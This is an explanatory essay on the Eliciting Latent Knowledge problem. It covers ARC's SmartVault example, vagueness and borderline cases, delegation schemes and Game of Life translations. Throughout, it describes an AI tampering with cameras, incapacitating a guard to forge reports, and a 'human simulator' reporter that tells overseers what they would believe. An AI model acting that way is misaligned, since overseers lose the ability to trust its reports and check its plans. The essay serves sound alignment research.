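# Do questions about AI catastrophe keep clear answers when ordinary concepts break down?

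## The argument and the terms it uses

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows about the world, including what its human overseers cannot check. It arises because a model that predicts the results of complicated plans may understand those results far better than the people who have to approve the plans. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on making powerful AI systems act as people intend. Alignment researchers still discuss the problem. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog lists it among the alignment tasks that people find hard to supervise, and ARC's home page, as copied on Longterm Wiki, still refers readers to the 2021 report for the organisation's broader agenda.

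A powerful AI may use different concepts from ours, and some of the questions we ask it may then have no right answer. Christiano and colleagues argued that AI can probably be made safe even so. They thought that whether people are alive and well is clear in any world that is going well, and becomes unclear only after something has gone wrong. The argument is short, and much of it depends on what its terms mean.

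### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain ELK with a story about a diamond kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators (devices that can act against a robber). The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated theft, so the owner has an AI operate them.

The central part of this AI is a predictor. Given what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence. People watch predicted videos and judge how good they look, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The AI then searches for an action sequence whose predicted video scores well. The system is useful because nobody has to understand the sequence itself. If the vault could use only plans its owner understood, it would stop only the thefts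 its owner could foresee.

This also makes the system dangerous, because a sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake, or puts a false picture in front of the camera, yields the same good video as one that protects the diamond. More cameras would help up to a point, but the ARC team did not want to rely on a contest in which people add sensors and the AI finds ways around them. A human guard who visits the vault and writes a report is one more sensor for this purpose, because in the worst case the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself.

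Their alternative is to ask the AI. If the predictor correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show, its calculations must have accounted for the tampering, and a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" should reveal that. The *reporter* is the part of the model trained to answer people's questions about what the model knows. In ARC's design, it shares the stage of the predictor that works out what is happening, but turns the result into words instead of a video.

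Training the reporter is hard because people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and tampers so clumsily that anyone can see it. Two different reporters could answer every training question correctly. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree as long as people can see what is happening. Once the AI finds a form of tampering that nobody could detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is on its pedestal. Nothing in the training data favours the translator, and if the people who label the data ever make a mistake, the data favour the simulator, which copies the mistake. Researchers still describe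 the problem in these two terms, as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) does in proposing a new way to train language models.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a more everyday example of the split. A language model might complete a sentence about breaking a mirror with "seven years of bad luck", then answer "no" when asked whether the superstition is true. Neither output is an error at the model's task, which is to produce the most likely continuation of the text, whether or not it is true.

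### Concepts that do not line up

To show how a direct translator might work, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. A person's net might hold a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might hold a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Translation is then easy to describe. The translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and picks the person's description that covers its location.

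An *ontology mismatch* is a difference between the basic concepts an AI uses to model the world and those people use. The diamond's coordinates are a mild example. The ARC team found a much more severe one while looking for better training data. They first considered letting a person run the vault and label the results, since whoever plans a deception knows about it. Next they considered using AI assistants to teach people more science, so that people could follow more of what the vault does. Finally they considered having people adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos. That model may contain no variable for a diamond or a robber, so people who adopted it would predict the camera's footage very well but have no idea how to say whether anyone had stolen the diamond.

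In one such mismatch, the AI might think in atoms where people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues consider this picture helpful but unlikely. In another, the AI might make long-range forecasts about society from principles about the spread of ideas, without reference to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about messy models, with little inside them that a person would recognise as a concept. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty of the problem.

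Often a mismatch only makes translation laborious, but sometimes it is doubtful that a definite translation exists. Suppose an AI explains influenza by viruses while its overseers explain it by miasma, or bad air, and they ask it whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill. Christiano and colleagues would like it to answer "yes" if the guests caught an infection there, because infection is the real basis of the pattern that people attribute to miasma, and "no" if someone poisoned them. But they add that the human notion of miasma is too thin to support unambiguous statements, and that they would not count a wrong answer about it as a failure of the reporter. For safety, it matters how far words like "alive" or "in control" might become similarly ambiguous in a world that a powerful AI has rearranged.

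### Vague words and hidden facts

Philosophers study questions without right answers under the heading of vagueness. A word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, and a *borderline case* is one in which full knowledge of the facts would still leave it unclear whether the word applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* opens with a riddle about whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him, which no further medical detail would settle. Someone could decide to use "decapitate" for the removal of any head, but that would replace the question with a different one in the same words. A *determinate question* is one that the facts and the ordinary meaning of its words together settle.

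Vagueness is different from ambiguity. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean anyone's offspring or a young person, and a speaker can clear this up by saying which. The second sense is also vague, and the speaker can't clear that up, because ordinary usage sets no exact age at which a person stops being a child. ARC's report uses "ambiguous" loosely, mostly for cases that philosophers would call vague.

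Many questions that seem unclear have answers that have not yet been found. A boy may seem a borderline case of obesity to people judging by eye until his mother calculates his body mass index. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a relative borderline case, because the question has an answer but the observers lack the means to find it. New evidence can resolve such cases. For example, detectives who could not tell which of two identical twins had committed a murder could sometimes do so once they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. An absolute borderline case is one that no method of inquiry could settle.

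This distinction is essential to ELK. If a thief swaps the diamond and a perfect false picture hides the theft, the owner cannot find out what happened, but the diamond is gone and the predictor's calculations reflect that. A working reporter would settle questions whose answers the model contains and people cannot discover, but it would not help with a question that the facts leave open. An overseer who says "I cannot tell whether these people are safe" might be facing either kind of question. People can also give up on a question too soon. "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" sounds like a question with no answer, but anyone can find the place by following the snake's rib cage to its end.

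Borderline cases give rise to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives the conditions for such an argument. The word must be true of the first case in an ordered series and false of the last, and the steps must be so small that the word seems to apply to both neighbouring cases or to neither. Words about safety meet these conditions. For example, someone who makes all their own decisions is in control of their life, someone who makes none is not, and a person can hand over decisions one at a time.

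The boundary between clear and unclear cases is also unclear, which makes it harder to follow the natural response of avoiding the unclear ones. Twilight separates day from night, for example, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it implies that "clearly safe" is a vague expression. Some philosophers consider higher-order vagueness an illusion, pointing out that ordinary speakers never talk about borderline cases of "borderline". The practical consequences for a safety rule may be small, as long as people choose a cut-off well inside the clear cases and admit that they chose it. The consequences are larger if a world can drift towards the unclear cases in steps that nobody notices.

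Philosophers also disagree about what a borderline case is. On most theories, the unclarity comes from the meanings of words. On the epistemic theory, which Timothy Williamson defends, every vague word has a sharp boundary whose position we cannot know, so one particular grain turns a collection into a heap. If this theory is right, every question about safety has an answer in the strictest sense, even if nobody could ever settle it. ARC's argument need not depend on which theory is right, provided that "determinate" means settled in a way that someone who knew all the other facts could recognise.

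### Four premises

Christiano and colleagues concentrate on a modest version of their problem. *Narrow elicitation* means eliciting answers only to questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was happening. This leaves out a lot. The AI does not have to explain new concepts, and when something happens that people have no way to ask about, it may put the event down to chance. Their case for thinking that so little could be enough takes up a few paragraphs of an appendix, and its structure is easier to examine as four premises:

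1. Safety needs only a few facts, because people can put off everything else.
2. In a world that is going well those facts are determinate, so unclarity about them is itself a warning.
3. The model's knowledge settles those facts.
4. A reporter that is right whenever the answer is determinate is good enough.

The first premise rests on *deferral*, which means leaving hard questions of value to future people whom the AI has kept safe and free to think. Nobody needs to decide today whether some alien form of life has moral worth if wiser people can decide later. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, an online question and answer, the reply on ARC's behalf describes the goal as an AI that gives people time, space and safety to work out what they want, and acts in the world to keep their options open. People would also choose when and how AI enters into their moral thinking, rather than being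 forced into it by competition.

ARC's appendix leaves open the list of facts that deferral needs, mentioning only whether people are "alive, healthy, happy, etc." The logic of deferral suggests a slightly different list. People must be alive to do the thinking. The thinking must be their own, which rules out coercion and tampering with their minds. They must also still be in control, so that their conclusions affect what happens.

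The argument depends mostly on its second premise. By the time it is unclear whether people are alive or well, Christiano and colleagues write, "something has already gone wrong". This yields the *warning rule*, which is to treat a world as unsafe if it is unclear whether people in it are safe. The rule is partly common sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if your ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", you are not free to believe that it is seaworthy. But the premise goes further. An honest shipyard might build a borderline ferry, and the ferry might cross without incident for years. ARC claims that human safety becomes unclear only when something has gone wrong. People living ordinary lives are clear cases of "alive" and "well", and it takes some disturbance of the ordinary course of things to make those words hard to apply.

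On the third premise, Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they list signs that together make a strong case that a model knew better than it answered. The question is plainly about something in the world, such as the diamond, and its rival answers are far apart. The thing has observable effects that people roughly understand, and the model can predict how people would use the relevant words, even in hypothetical cases. Lastly, some feature of the model's calculations tracks the thing, and the model predicts as well as it does because of that feature. This last sign may be missing when a fact never affects what the sensors show, because a predictor learns what it needs in order to predict and may never have learned that fact. So the third premise is a bet that the difference between people who are safe and people who only look safe matters to the model's own predictions and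 plans.

The fourth premise sets the standard of success. ARC's formal statement of the goal requires that the model never give an answer it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. In a borderline case no answer is unambiguously worse, so the reporter may give any answer. This makes the technical problem easier but fits poorly with the warning rule, because a reporter that answers "yes, they are safe" in an unclear case warns nobody. One remedy is to let the reporter answer "unclear", but the boundary between clear and unclear cases is itself blurred. ARC's wording suggests another remedy, which is to ask a different question. If cases become unclear only when something has already gone wrong, then some other question, perhaps about how the situation came about, should have a clear and alarming answer.

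### Delegation, one day at a time

Deferral leaves a practical problem, because an AI has to choose between actions now, before the people whose judgment is supposed to count have made that judgment. Asking the AI "How good are the consequences of this action?" would not solve this, since the question is far outside narrow elicitation and a good answer might need concepts that people do not have. Christiano and colleagues sketch a different approach, which they call *indirect normativity*. They define what is good through a process by which people would find it out. In its simplest form, for a world without chance, the approach works as follows.

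1. The AI considers many possible worlds, each the result of a different course of action. Most of these contain people to whom someone today could hand over the decision. The usual choice is a version of oneself from the near future.
2. The person compares the candidates by asking the reporter plain questions about what has happened to them. Suppose the AI could lock the door tonight or leave it unlocked. If tomorrow's self in the first world has eaten and tomorrow's self in the second has missed a meal, the person will tend to pick the first. Nobody tries to calculate the long-run consequences of the choice.
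3. The chosen delegate, H₁, then picks a favourite, H₂, from the same range of worlds and by the same means. Because H₁ does not exist yet, the AI has to predict what H₁ would say. H₂ picks H₃, and so on for a long time.
4. The AI predicts how much the last delegate would like each of the actions open to it now, and chooses on that basis.

Each delegate needs to look only a short way ahead. The delegates can learn over many rounds, so the last of them may understand considerations that the first person could not have followed. The first person can still have preferences about these matters by trusting the chain of delegates. Christiano and colleagues do not expect an AI to predict the views of people so far in the future, at least in any detail. It has to understand that future people will be unhappy to find themselves powerless, which is reason enough to keep people safe, gain influence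 on their behalf, and hold that influence until they know what they want. An AI could cheat by making future people easy to please, so ARC would have someone other than the people living in a possible world evaluate it.

The proposal depends on four stated assumptions:

- It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while an AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and preserve options.
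- People can accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what is good, and in the meantime do the basics as current moral views understand them. Doing the basics must not get in the way of acquiring resources.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can do basic reasoning about their situation.

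Even if all four hold, the chain might go astray. It somewhat resembles a sorites series. A person may reasonably trust who they will be tomorrow, and that later self may reasonably trust the next day's, but after ten thousand such steps the decision may lie with someone the first person would have found appalling. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as essentially inevitable, since people living without AI also decide from day to day what sort of person to become, and any hope that they will reach good conclusions rests on the same "bucket brigade". Technical problems also remain. In a world with chance, each step has to select a probability distribution over delegates, and the AI must answer questions about what people would say in futures that never happen, which a solution to ELK may not enable it to do.

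Christiano and colleagues at ARC see "a good chance" that narrow elicitation is sufficient for deploying powerful AI safely, but they do not present any of their argument as proven. They describe the delegation scheme as an illustration that is not fully precise and may not be desirable. Even if narrow elicitation proves insufficient, they would start with it because they consider it a sensible first step towards anything more ambitious. They acknowledge that it does not catch subtle manipulation, which they hope to handle by other means.

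### False reassurance and false alarm

Read strictly, the second premise says that if a world is going well, then it is clear that people are safe. This is equivalent to the warning rule that if it is not clear that people are safe, the world is not going well. A *false alarm* is a counterexample to this rule, a case where the safety question has no clear answer but nothing has gone wrong.

Anyone who acts on the rule also needs the opposite direction to hold. They will go ahead when the answer is a clear "yes", so a clear "yes" has to mean that the world is going well. There may be cases of *false reassurance*, in which the safety question has a clear "yes" but the world is going badly. The first premise was meant to exclude these cases by picking facts that are sufficient for safety, and the second has to rule out those facts staying clear while everything around them goes wrong.

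| Answer to "Are people safe?" | The world is going well | The world is going badly |
|---|---|---|
| Clear "yes" | Correct | False reassurance |
| Unclear | False alarm | Correct warning |

A false alarm seems the less harmful of the two mistakes, because it only makes the AI pass up a good plan. False alarms do more harm if they are common, and there is some reason to expect them to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, borderline cases tend to turn up in unfamiliar situations, because people leave their criteria undeveloped where they see no need for a decision. New medicine and new technology constantly create unfamiliar situations, many of them welcome. An AI that treated every such situation as a disaster would keep the world roughly as it is, and its owners would be under pressure to switch the rule off.

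False reassurance is more dangerous, and knowing that it is rare would not be much comfort, because the SmartVault searches for plans that score well rather than picking them at random. Even if only a handful of the possible plans lead to a bad world in which every safety question has a clear "yes", a thorough search may well find one. A better reporter would not help either. The human simulator misleads people by giving false answers, but false reassurance can occur even with a flawless direct translator, whose answers are all true, because the fault is in the questions.

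Every case, from the stolen diamond to the slow loss of human influence, therefore needs checking for both errors, since a case without one may still have the other. The check also requires a judgment, made independently of the safety question, about whether the world in the example is going well. Otherwise every alarm would be correct by definition. A case counts as unclear only if the facts leave the question open. If the facts settle the answer but people have no way to find it out, that is the ordinary ELK problem, which the reporter is meant to solve.

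## The stolen diamond: a fact that stays clear when concepts differ

The diamond suits ARC's argument better than any other case because it is one solid object, its presence has little to do with anyone's values, and its being there is very different from its being gone. But it isn't obvious that the question of whether it is still there has a clear answer for an AI with no concept of a diamond. This is easiest to check in a world simple enough to write out both the human's and the AI's vocabularies in full. Christiano and colleagues do this with the Game of Life, a grid-based world devised by the mathematician John Conway.

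### Cells and gliders

The Game of Life is a simulated world whose only physics is a set of rules for updating a grid of square cells. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

In ARC's example, the predictor knows these rules. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the observations so far, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The people in this world know nothing about cells. They see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 region, and they explain the changing totals with a short list of objects, such as type A, which has size 4 and stays still, and type D, which has size 5 and moves diagonally.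 When they can't make sense of the totals, they speak of "active" stuff, which throws off a D on about 2% of steps. They can reason quite well in these terms. If a D is at position (4, 10) at step 30, they expect it at (5, 11) at step 34.

A D, which players of the game call a glider, is five live cells whose pattern reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. The predictor has no variable for a glider and the people have none for a cell, but a direct translator is easy to write using a dictionary that gives the cell pattern for each object word. To find the probability that a D is at a certain place and time, the translator adds up the probabilities of the remaining histories in which the pattern appears there. If three histories remain, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the pattern appears in the first two, the answer is 80%. The human simulator works out, for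 each history, which totals people would see and how likely they would then think it was that a D was there, and averages the results.

The two reporters disagree when the totals are misleading. A glider has five live cells at every step, but so does the "boat", a pattern that never moves. A glider may take up to about 4,000 steps to cross a region, and until it leaves, people can't tell from a total of five which pattern they have, although the grid contains only one of them.

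### When is it a glider?

A different kind of uncertainty appears if someone starts to alter the glider. In these patterns, "O" is a live cell and all surrounding cells are dead.

```
Pattern 1      Pattern 2      Pattern 3

 . O .          . . .          . . O .
 . . O          . . O          O . . O
 O O O          O O O          . O O O
```

Pattern 1 is a glider, and everyone who knows the rules would say so. Pattern 2 is the same except that it lacks the top cell. After three steps it turns into a ring of six cells that never changes again, so it is clearly not a glider.

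Pattern 3 is harder to classify. Its three right-hand columns are identical to pattern 1, with one extra live cell on the left. That cell dies at the next step, but it changes which of its neighbours live, producing another five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, which takes 1,103 steps to settle down. Under a dictionary that matches shapes, pattern 3 contains a glider. Someone who uses "glider" to mean a thing that moves diagonally could reasonably disagree, since these five cells never travel anywhere.

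The dictionary could require an empty margin around the shape. Nothing in the Game of Life spreads faster than one cell per step, so a wider margin guarantees a longer flight, but it is unclear how long the flight must be. A shape with a million steps of open grid ahead of it is a glider, while five cells that fall into the same arrangement for one step in the middle of an explosion are a coincidence. Other shapes might travel for anywhere from four to four hundred steps before debris hits them, and the word does not start to apply at any particular number. Someone could know the state of every cell at every step and still not know whether to call these shapes gliders, which makes them borderline cases in the strict sense.

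ARC's example has no such cases, because Christiano and colleagues stipulate the dictionary. They admit that they have no precise way to specify a translator's dictionary in general, or even a firm reason to expect that one exists. Informally, they suggest that the AI's model and the human model both predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way. A translator should therefore use the AI model's correspondence to get from that model to the world, and then the human model's to get from the world to human concepts.

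The example still supports ARC's point that a question can have an answer even when the AI's basic concepts are completely different from human ones. The trouble with pattern 3 comes from the human word "glider", and it would remain even if the AI used the same word.

### The diamond on its pedestal

If the SmartVault's predictor tracked atoms, the dictionary entry for "diamond" would describe carbon atoms bonded in a certain lattice. A thief who swaps the diamond for a glass copy leaves no such lattice on the pedestal, so every sensible version of the entry implies that no diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues treat a quick swap as a central example of undetectable robbery. They contrast it with a non-central one, in which someone replaces the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms, one by one, over many years. The pedestal then clearly still holds a diamond, but it is unclear whether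 it is the owner's diamond, even to someone who knows the history of every atom.

The question "Is there a diamond on the pedestal?" can give false reassurance. If a thief takes a famous stone and leaves a less valuable diamond of the same size, the answer is still a clear "yes". Asking "Is the same diamond on the pedestal?" would reveal this theft, but it can also raise false alarms. If the owner has a jeweller split the stone into two better ones, it may be unclear whether the same diamond is still there, even though nothing has gone wrong. For odd replacements, ARC would rather ask what caused the thing on the pedestal to look as it does.

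Neither problem arises in the ordinary theft. The diamond was there and is now somewhere else, and an AI that models only atoms has enough information to report this.

### Can a fact be clear if nobody could discover it?

Readers questioned how far this goes in comments on the Alignment Research Center's post announcing its report. Ramana Kumar, an alignment researcher, separated two problems. In the first, the camera doesn't show facts that would settle how to label a predicted outcome. In the second, the world has become so strange that even with a complete view of it, people would have to think further about what the label should be.

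Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu replied that ELK is mainly about the first problem. Cotra added that people need to understand the outcome of a theft but not its method. If a robber used technology that nobody could explain to the owner, the owner would still understand that the diamond had left the room. Xu also wanted to include part of the second problem, and have the AI answer questions about diamonds however alien the world becomes. Xu counts a question as narrow if the state of the world always resolves it, and suggested treating "questions about diamonds are narrow" as an empirical claim. The world may become stranger faster than people can learn to understand it, and clear answers to narrow questions would give AIs a reason to keep people's immediate surroundings understandable while those people think.

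Paul Christiano accepted Kumar's distinction but did not want to apply it to whole states of the world. In a world with one normal room and one crazy room, questions about the normal room are easy even though questions about the crazy room are hard. Real cases would mix the two more finely. This helps with the diamond, because its presence can stay clear while much else becomes obscure. It is less helpful for the warning rule, because a world could go badly wrong in the obscure places while the questions people ask still have clear answers.

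Kumar also doubted that a fact could be unambiguous if no set of observations would reveal it. Xu had given the example of tiny robots that filter everything people see, but Kumar pointed out that "any set of observations" ought to include disabling the robots and then looking. Some observations may be impossible because people cannot make the necessary intervention, but then whether a fact can be observed depends largely on which interventions count as possible.

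Christiano replied that the difference is easy to see in toy universes. One can specify exactly which features of a simple world give rise to people's beliefs about diamonds, then describe a situation that lacks those features, even though people could do nothing to find this out. In the Game of Life, for example, the six-cell ring that grows out of pattern 2 never changes, and neither does another six-cell pattern, the "ship". People who see only totals could never tell a lone ring from a lone ship, however long they watched, even though the grid clearly contains one or the other.

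The same disagreement came up over a training method that Kumar proposed. Part of the model would learn to suggest experiments that people could carry out and whose results they would confidently predict wrongly if the AI had tricked them. Kumar expected some such experiment to expose any tampering, because beliefs about the world must affect what people expect to experience. Xu objected that if the model may suggest any experiment, it can surprise people even when the diamond is safe, for instance by having them mix 1,000 chemicals that turn out to produce self-replicating proteins. But if it may suggest only experiments people understand, Xu argued, it will miss a fake diamond that only a complicated imaging technique would reveal. Kumar agreed that the method did not separate "was I tricking you?" from "can I trick you after the fact?"

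Christiano and Xu seem to be right that a fact can be settled even when people have no way to learn it. But Kumar's doubt applies to the AI as well. A predictor that receives only totals can't tell the ring from the ship either, so the best its translator can do is report the odds. This is the gap in ARC's third premise. The gap usually doesn't arise with a stolen diamond, because the theft affects what the model has to predict.

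### Whose idea of "the same diamond"?

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments to the Alignment Research Center post that whether a diamond is still the same one depends partly on how people model diamonds, and is not simply "out there in the diamond". An AI that searches hard for plans that look good may find the cases where the details of the human model matter. Steiner did not object to eliciting knowledge relevant to judgments that people are competent to make, but worried about assuming that people are competent at every judgment of interest until something goes wrong.

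In a longer comment, Steiner denied that there is a single state of "knowing all the facts". The same facts can be explained to a person in several ways, and even in mildly interesting cases the person may reach different conclusions depending on the explanation. Steiner said that appealing to a fully informed person is like telling someone to "just use the true model of the axioms". In mathematical logic, many structures can satisfy the same axioms, and adding the word "true" does not select one of them.

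Averaging over the possible explanations may work when people tend to converge on a few sensible answers, but it would not solve this in general. In some cases people care about how they receive information, and would call the plain average biased. In others they do not converge well at all, and Steiner would want the AI to notice that people are out of their depth and give their opinion little weight.

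Christiano replied that ELK requires only answers that are not unambiguously bad. If the facts could be revealed in some way that would let a person defensibly agree with the AI, its answer is probably acceptable. ELK also never involves asking how good an outcome is, and Christiano asked for a concrete case in which people might judge differently and choosing the wrong judgment would be catastrophic. Steiner took this as a request for cases in which people would sometimes make catastrophic judgments. Steiner thought that such cases exist and that an AI's search for plans may push towards them.

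Suppose the SmartVault's AI gets approval for any plan after which the reporter says there is a diamond on the pedestal. Suppose also that a glass stone with a diamond coating is easier to protect than the original. Glass with a very thin coating is clearly a fake, and a diamond with a speck of glass inside is still a diamond, but someone could defend a "yes" for some stones in between. The AI has a reason to choose one of those stones, and ARC's standard would not count the reporter's "yes" about it as a failure.

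The ordinary theft is still clear, but Steiner's objection shows that a question can be clear in the cases people have in mind and unclear in the cases an AI selects. With diamonds, the owner can easily fix this by asking how much of the stone is glass. That works because the owner already knows what to ask about and can replace the vague question with precise physical ones.

### Translating between two sets of features

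Researchers have since begun formal work on translating between human concepts and a model's. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study how to learn what people value from feedback that rests on mistaken beliefs. They represent a person's concepts as a list of features, and give each feature a numerical strength in every possible course of events. The value of a course of events is the sum of these strengths, weighted by how much the person likes each feature. The person's feedback follows the same formula, but uses the strengths the person believes are present.

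One example is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it. If a grasp is worth 1 point, the evaluator gives 1 point when the hand should get 0. Someone who knows what the evaluator believed can give the point for actual grasps instead, and avoid training the robot to hover in front of the ball.

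Nobody has a full list of anyone's features, so Lang and Forré ask when a different list can replace the true one. They prove that a substitute list can represent everything the true list can if a linear map (a set of weighted sums) turns its features into the person's in a way that fits the person's beliefs about what they observe. They propose looking for a suitable list inside large AI models. This resembles existing work with sparse autoencoders, which map a language model's internal activity linearly onto features people can interpret.

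The linear condition is hard to meet. Suppose a model's only features at a given moment are the nine cells of a three-by-three square, and "glider" should score 1 for pattern 1 and 0 for everything else. A single live cell is not a glider, so the weight on each cell has to be zero, and the sum for a real glider is then zero too. A linear translation could work only if the model's features were closer to human ones. Lang and Forré also assume that every human feature has a definite strength in every course of events. A coated stone can score 0.6 for "diamond", but that score does not settle whether the owner should accept it as a diamond.

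### A clear question can get a dishonest answer

Even if translation were easy and every question had a clear answer, the reporter might not give that answer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of this using causal influence diagrams, which extend Bayes nets with nodes for an agent's decisions and for the score on which developers train it. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides. All other variables are latent for that agent, meaning it can at best infer them. The developers have latent variables too, and their scoring cannot depend directly on them.

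A latent variable can still have a definite value. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Gottfried Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846.

In Friedl and colleagues' main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Each question is about the value of one variable. The developers can't observe whether the sun was shining, so they can't directly check the AI's answers about sunshine. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model and observations. If an agent thinks the sun was probably shining and says so, its answer is honest even if the day was overcast. The two standards coincide when the agent has enough ability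 and information to work out the answer, so rewarding true answers seems a promising way to train an honest agent.

As ARC described, the difficulty is that the developers reward whatever their evaluator believes to be true. An AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels may learn to predict the engineer's verdict, even if all the labels are correct. It would then approve code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a more general name for ARC's human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

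The main theorem covers training methods that don't distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, such a method may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict. In that case, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator, because it copies the mistakes.

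These results hold even when the concepts are clear. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, that every variable has its own name, and that each question refers unambiguously to one variable. They set aside ontology mismatch, and note that it is hard to say what an honest answer would be if the variable in question matched nothing in the agent's model. Under these assumptions, the SmartVault question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" has a clear meaning and a clear answer. The AI may know that answer and still say "yes" after the diamond is stolen.

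The main theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. It does not rule out training methods that look inside the model or favour some kinds of reporter. But favouring some kinds can lead to the wrong reporter, as the Game of Life shows. A direct translator has to store the full cell pattern of every object, so its dictionary grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave, and Christiano and colleagues expect these to grow more slowly. The dictionary is tiny for a five-cell glider, but for a very large spaceship (any pattern that travels across the grid) it could be longer than the entire human model, and matching it against the grid could take more computing time. A training method that favours simple or fast reporters might then select the human simulator, even though the predictor has computed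 the spaceship's exact position.

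## The replaced chair and the manufactured strawberry: asking for causes

When it is unclear what an object is, ARC would ask why it looks the way it does. Christiano and colleagues say their core interest is the history behind "humans look safe."

Suppose a predicted video shows people living ordinary lives. Viewers will assume the simple explanation, that the AI met these people's needs, they carried on as usual, and working cameras recorded them. The same video could also come from a camera pointed at a moving picture, at automata, or at actors ordered to look happy. Each of these alternatives requires extra work from someone. A moving picture, for example, can show almost anything, so it will show people going about their business only if someone deliberately makes it do so.

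ELK should let an overseer distinguish the simple story from the others, but it need not reveal which of the others is true. Even the answer that the people look normal by chance would be enough, since the overseer would then know that the simple story is false.

### Chairs, strawberries and bad air

An AI might model the world as physical fields in constant change, while its overseer thinks in solid objects. At 7:06 the overseer asks whether this is the chair that was there at 7:05. The AI's model may contain no single object that lasts from one minute to the next, but Christiano and colleagues still want it to answer "yes". The overseer uses "the same chair" to explain why the chair looks practically identical a minute later, and that explanation is right. If someone had swapped the chair for a copy at 7:05, the explanation would be wrong, but it would still be clear whether the chair was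 the same and why it looked the same. It would be a different chair, and it would look the same because someone chose it to.

If someone replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, only one of the two questions keeps a clear answer. It is unclear, even to someone who watched every step, whether the result is the same chair. Philosophers call this puzzle the ship of Theseus, after a ship whose keepers gradually replaced every plank. But it is plainly false that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. A real ship repaired over many years also looks the same because of replacements, but for an innocent reason, since shipwrights tend to choose new parts that resemble the old ones. So asking about causes reveals that someone made replacements, but the overseer still has to decide whether to object to them.

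Next, suppose people ask an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. It may be unclear whether the result is a strawberry, because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as one. ARC would ask why something that looks like a strawberry is on the plate, and does not expect ELK to answer whether it is one. For an ordinary strawberry, the answer is that someone picked it from a strawberry plant. For the manufactured one, the best answer in human terms may be that atoms randomly came together in that shape, or that something beyond human understanding happened.

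An AI could get round this question by building a plant first and taking the fruit from it. It would then be unclear whether the artificial plant counts as a strawberry plant, since it might have the right DNA. The overseer can ask the same question about the plant. An ordinary strawberry plant grew from the seed of an earlier one, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI had done anything strange in the world and was undoubtedly a strawberry plant. Christiano and colleagues hope that people could confirm in a similar way that human reflection is working correctly.

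A question about a chain of causes is only as clear as its description of each step. Growers mostly multiply strawberries from runners, the long shoots by which a plant clones itself, so an overseer who insisted on seed would raise a false alarm about most of the strawberries in the shops. An overseer who allowed any method of copying a plant might have to accept a plant that a machine had assembled from a DNA sequence. The question also covers only what the overseer thinks to ask about. If someone sprays poison on a strawberry from an ordinary line of plants, it still looks like a strawberry for the normal reason, and an overseer who approved it on that basis would be falsely reassured.

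The party and miasma case is harder because the overseers' concept is mistaken. It is unclear whether there was miasma, since nothing quite matches the theory of bad air. But it is still fairly clear whether the guests fell ill through the process that usually makes people fall ill together. That process is infection, and a poisoner working from the guest list would produce the same pattern only by coincidence. Christiano and colleagues concede that the boundaries are fuzzier here than with the chair. A deliberate release of influenza virus at the party would be hard to classify, because the guests would have a real infection that someone had planned.

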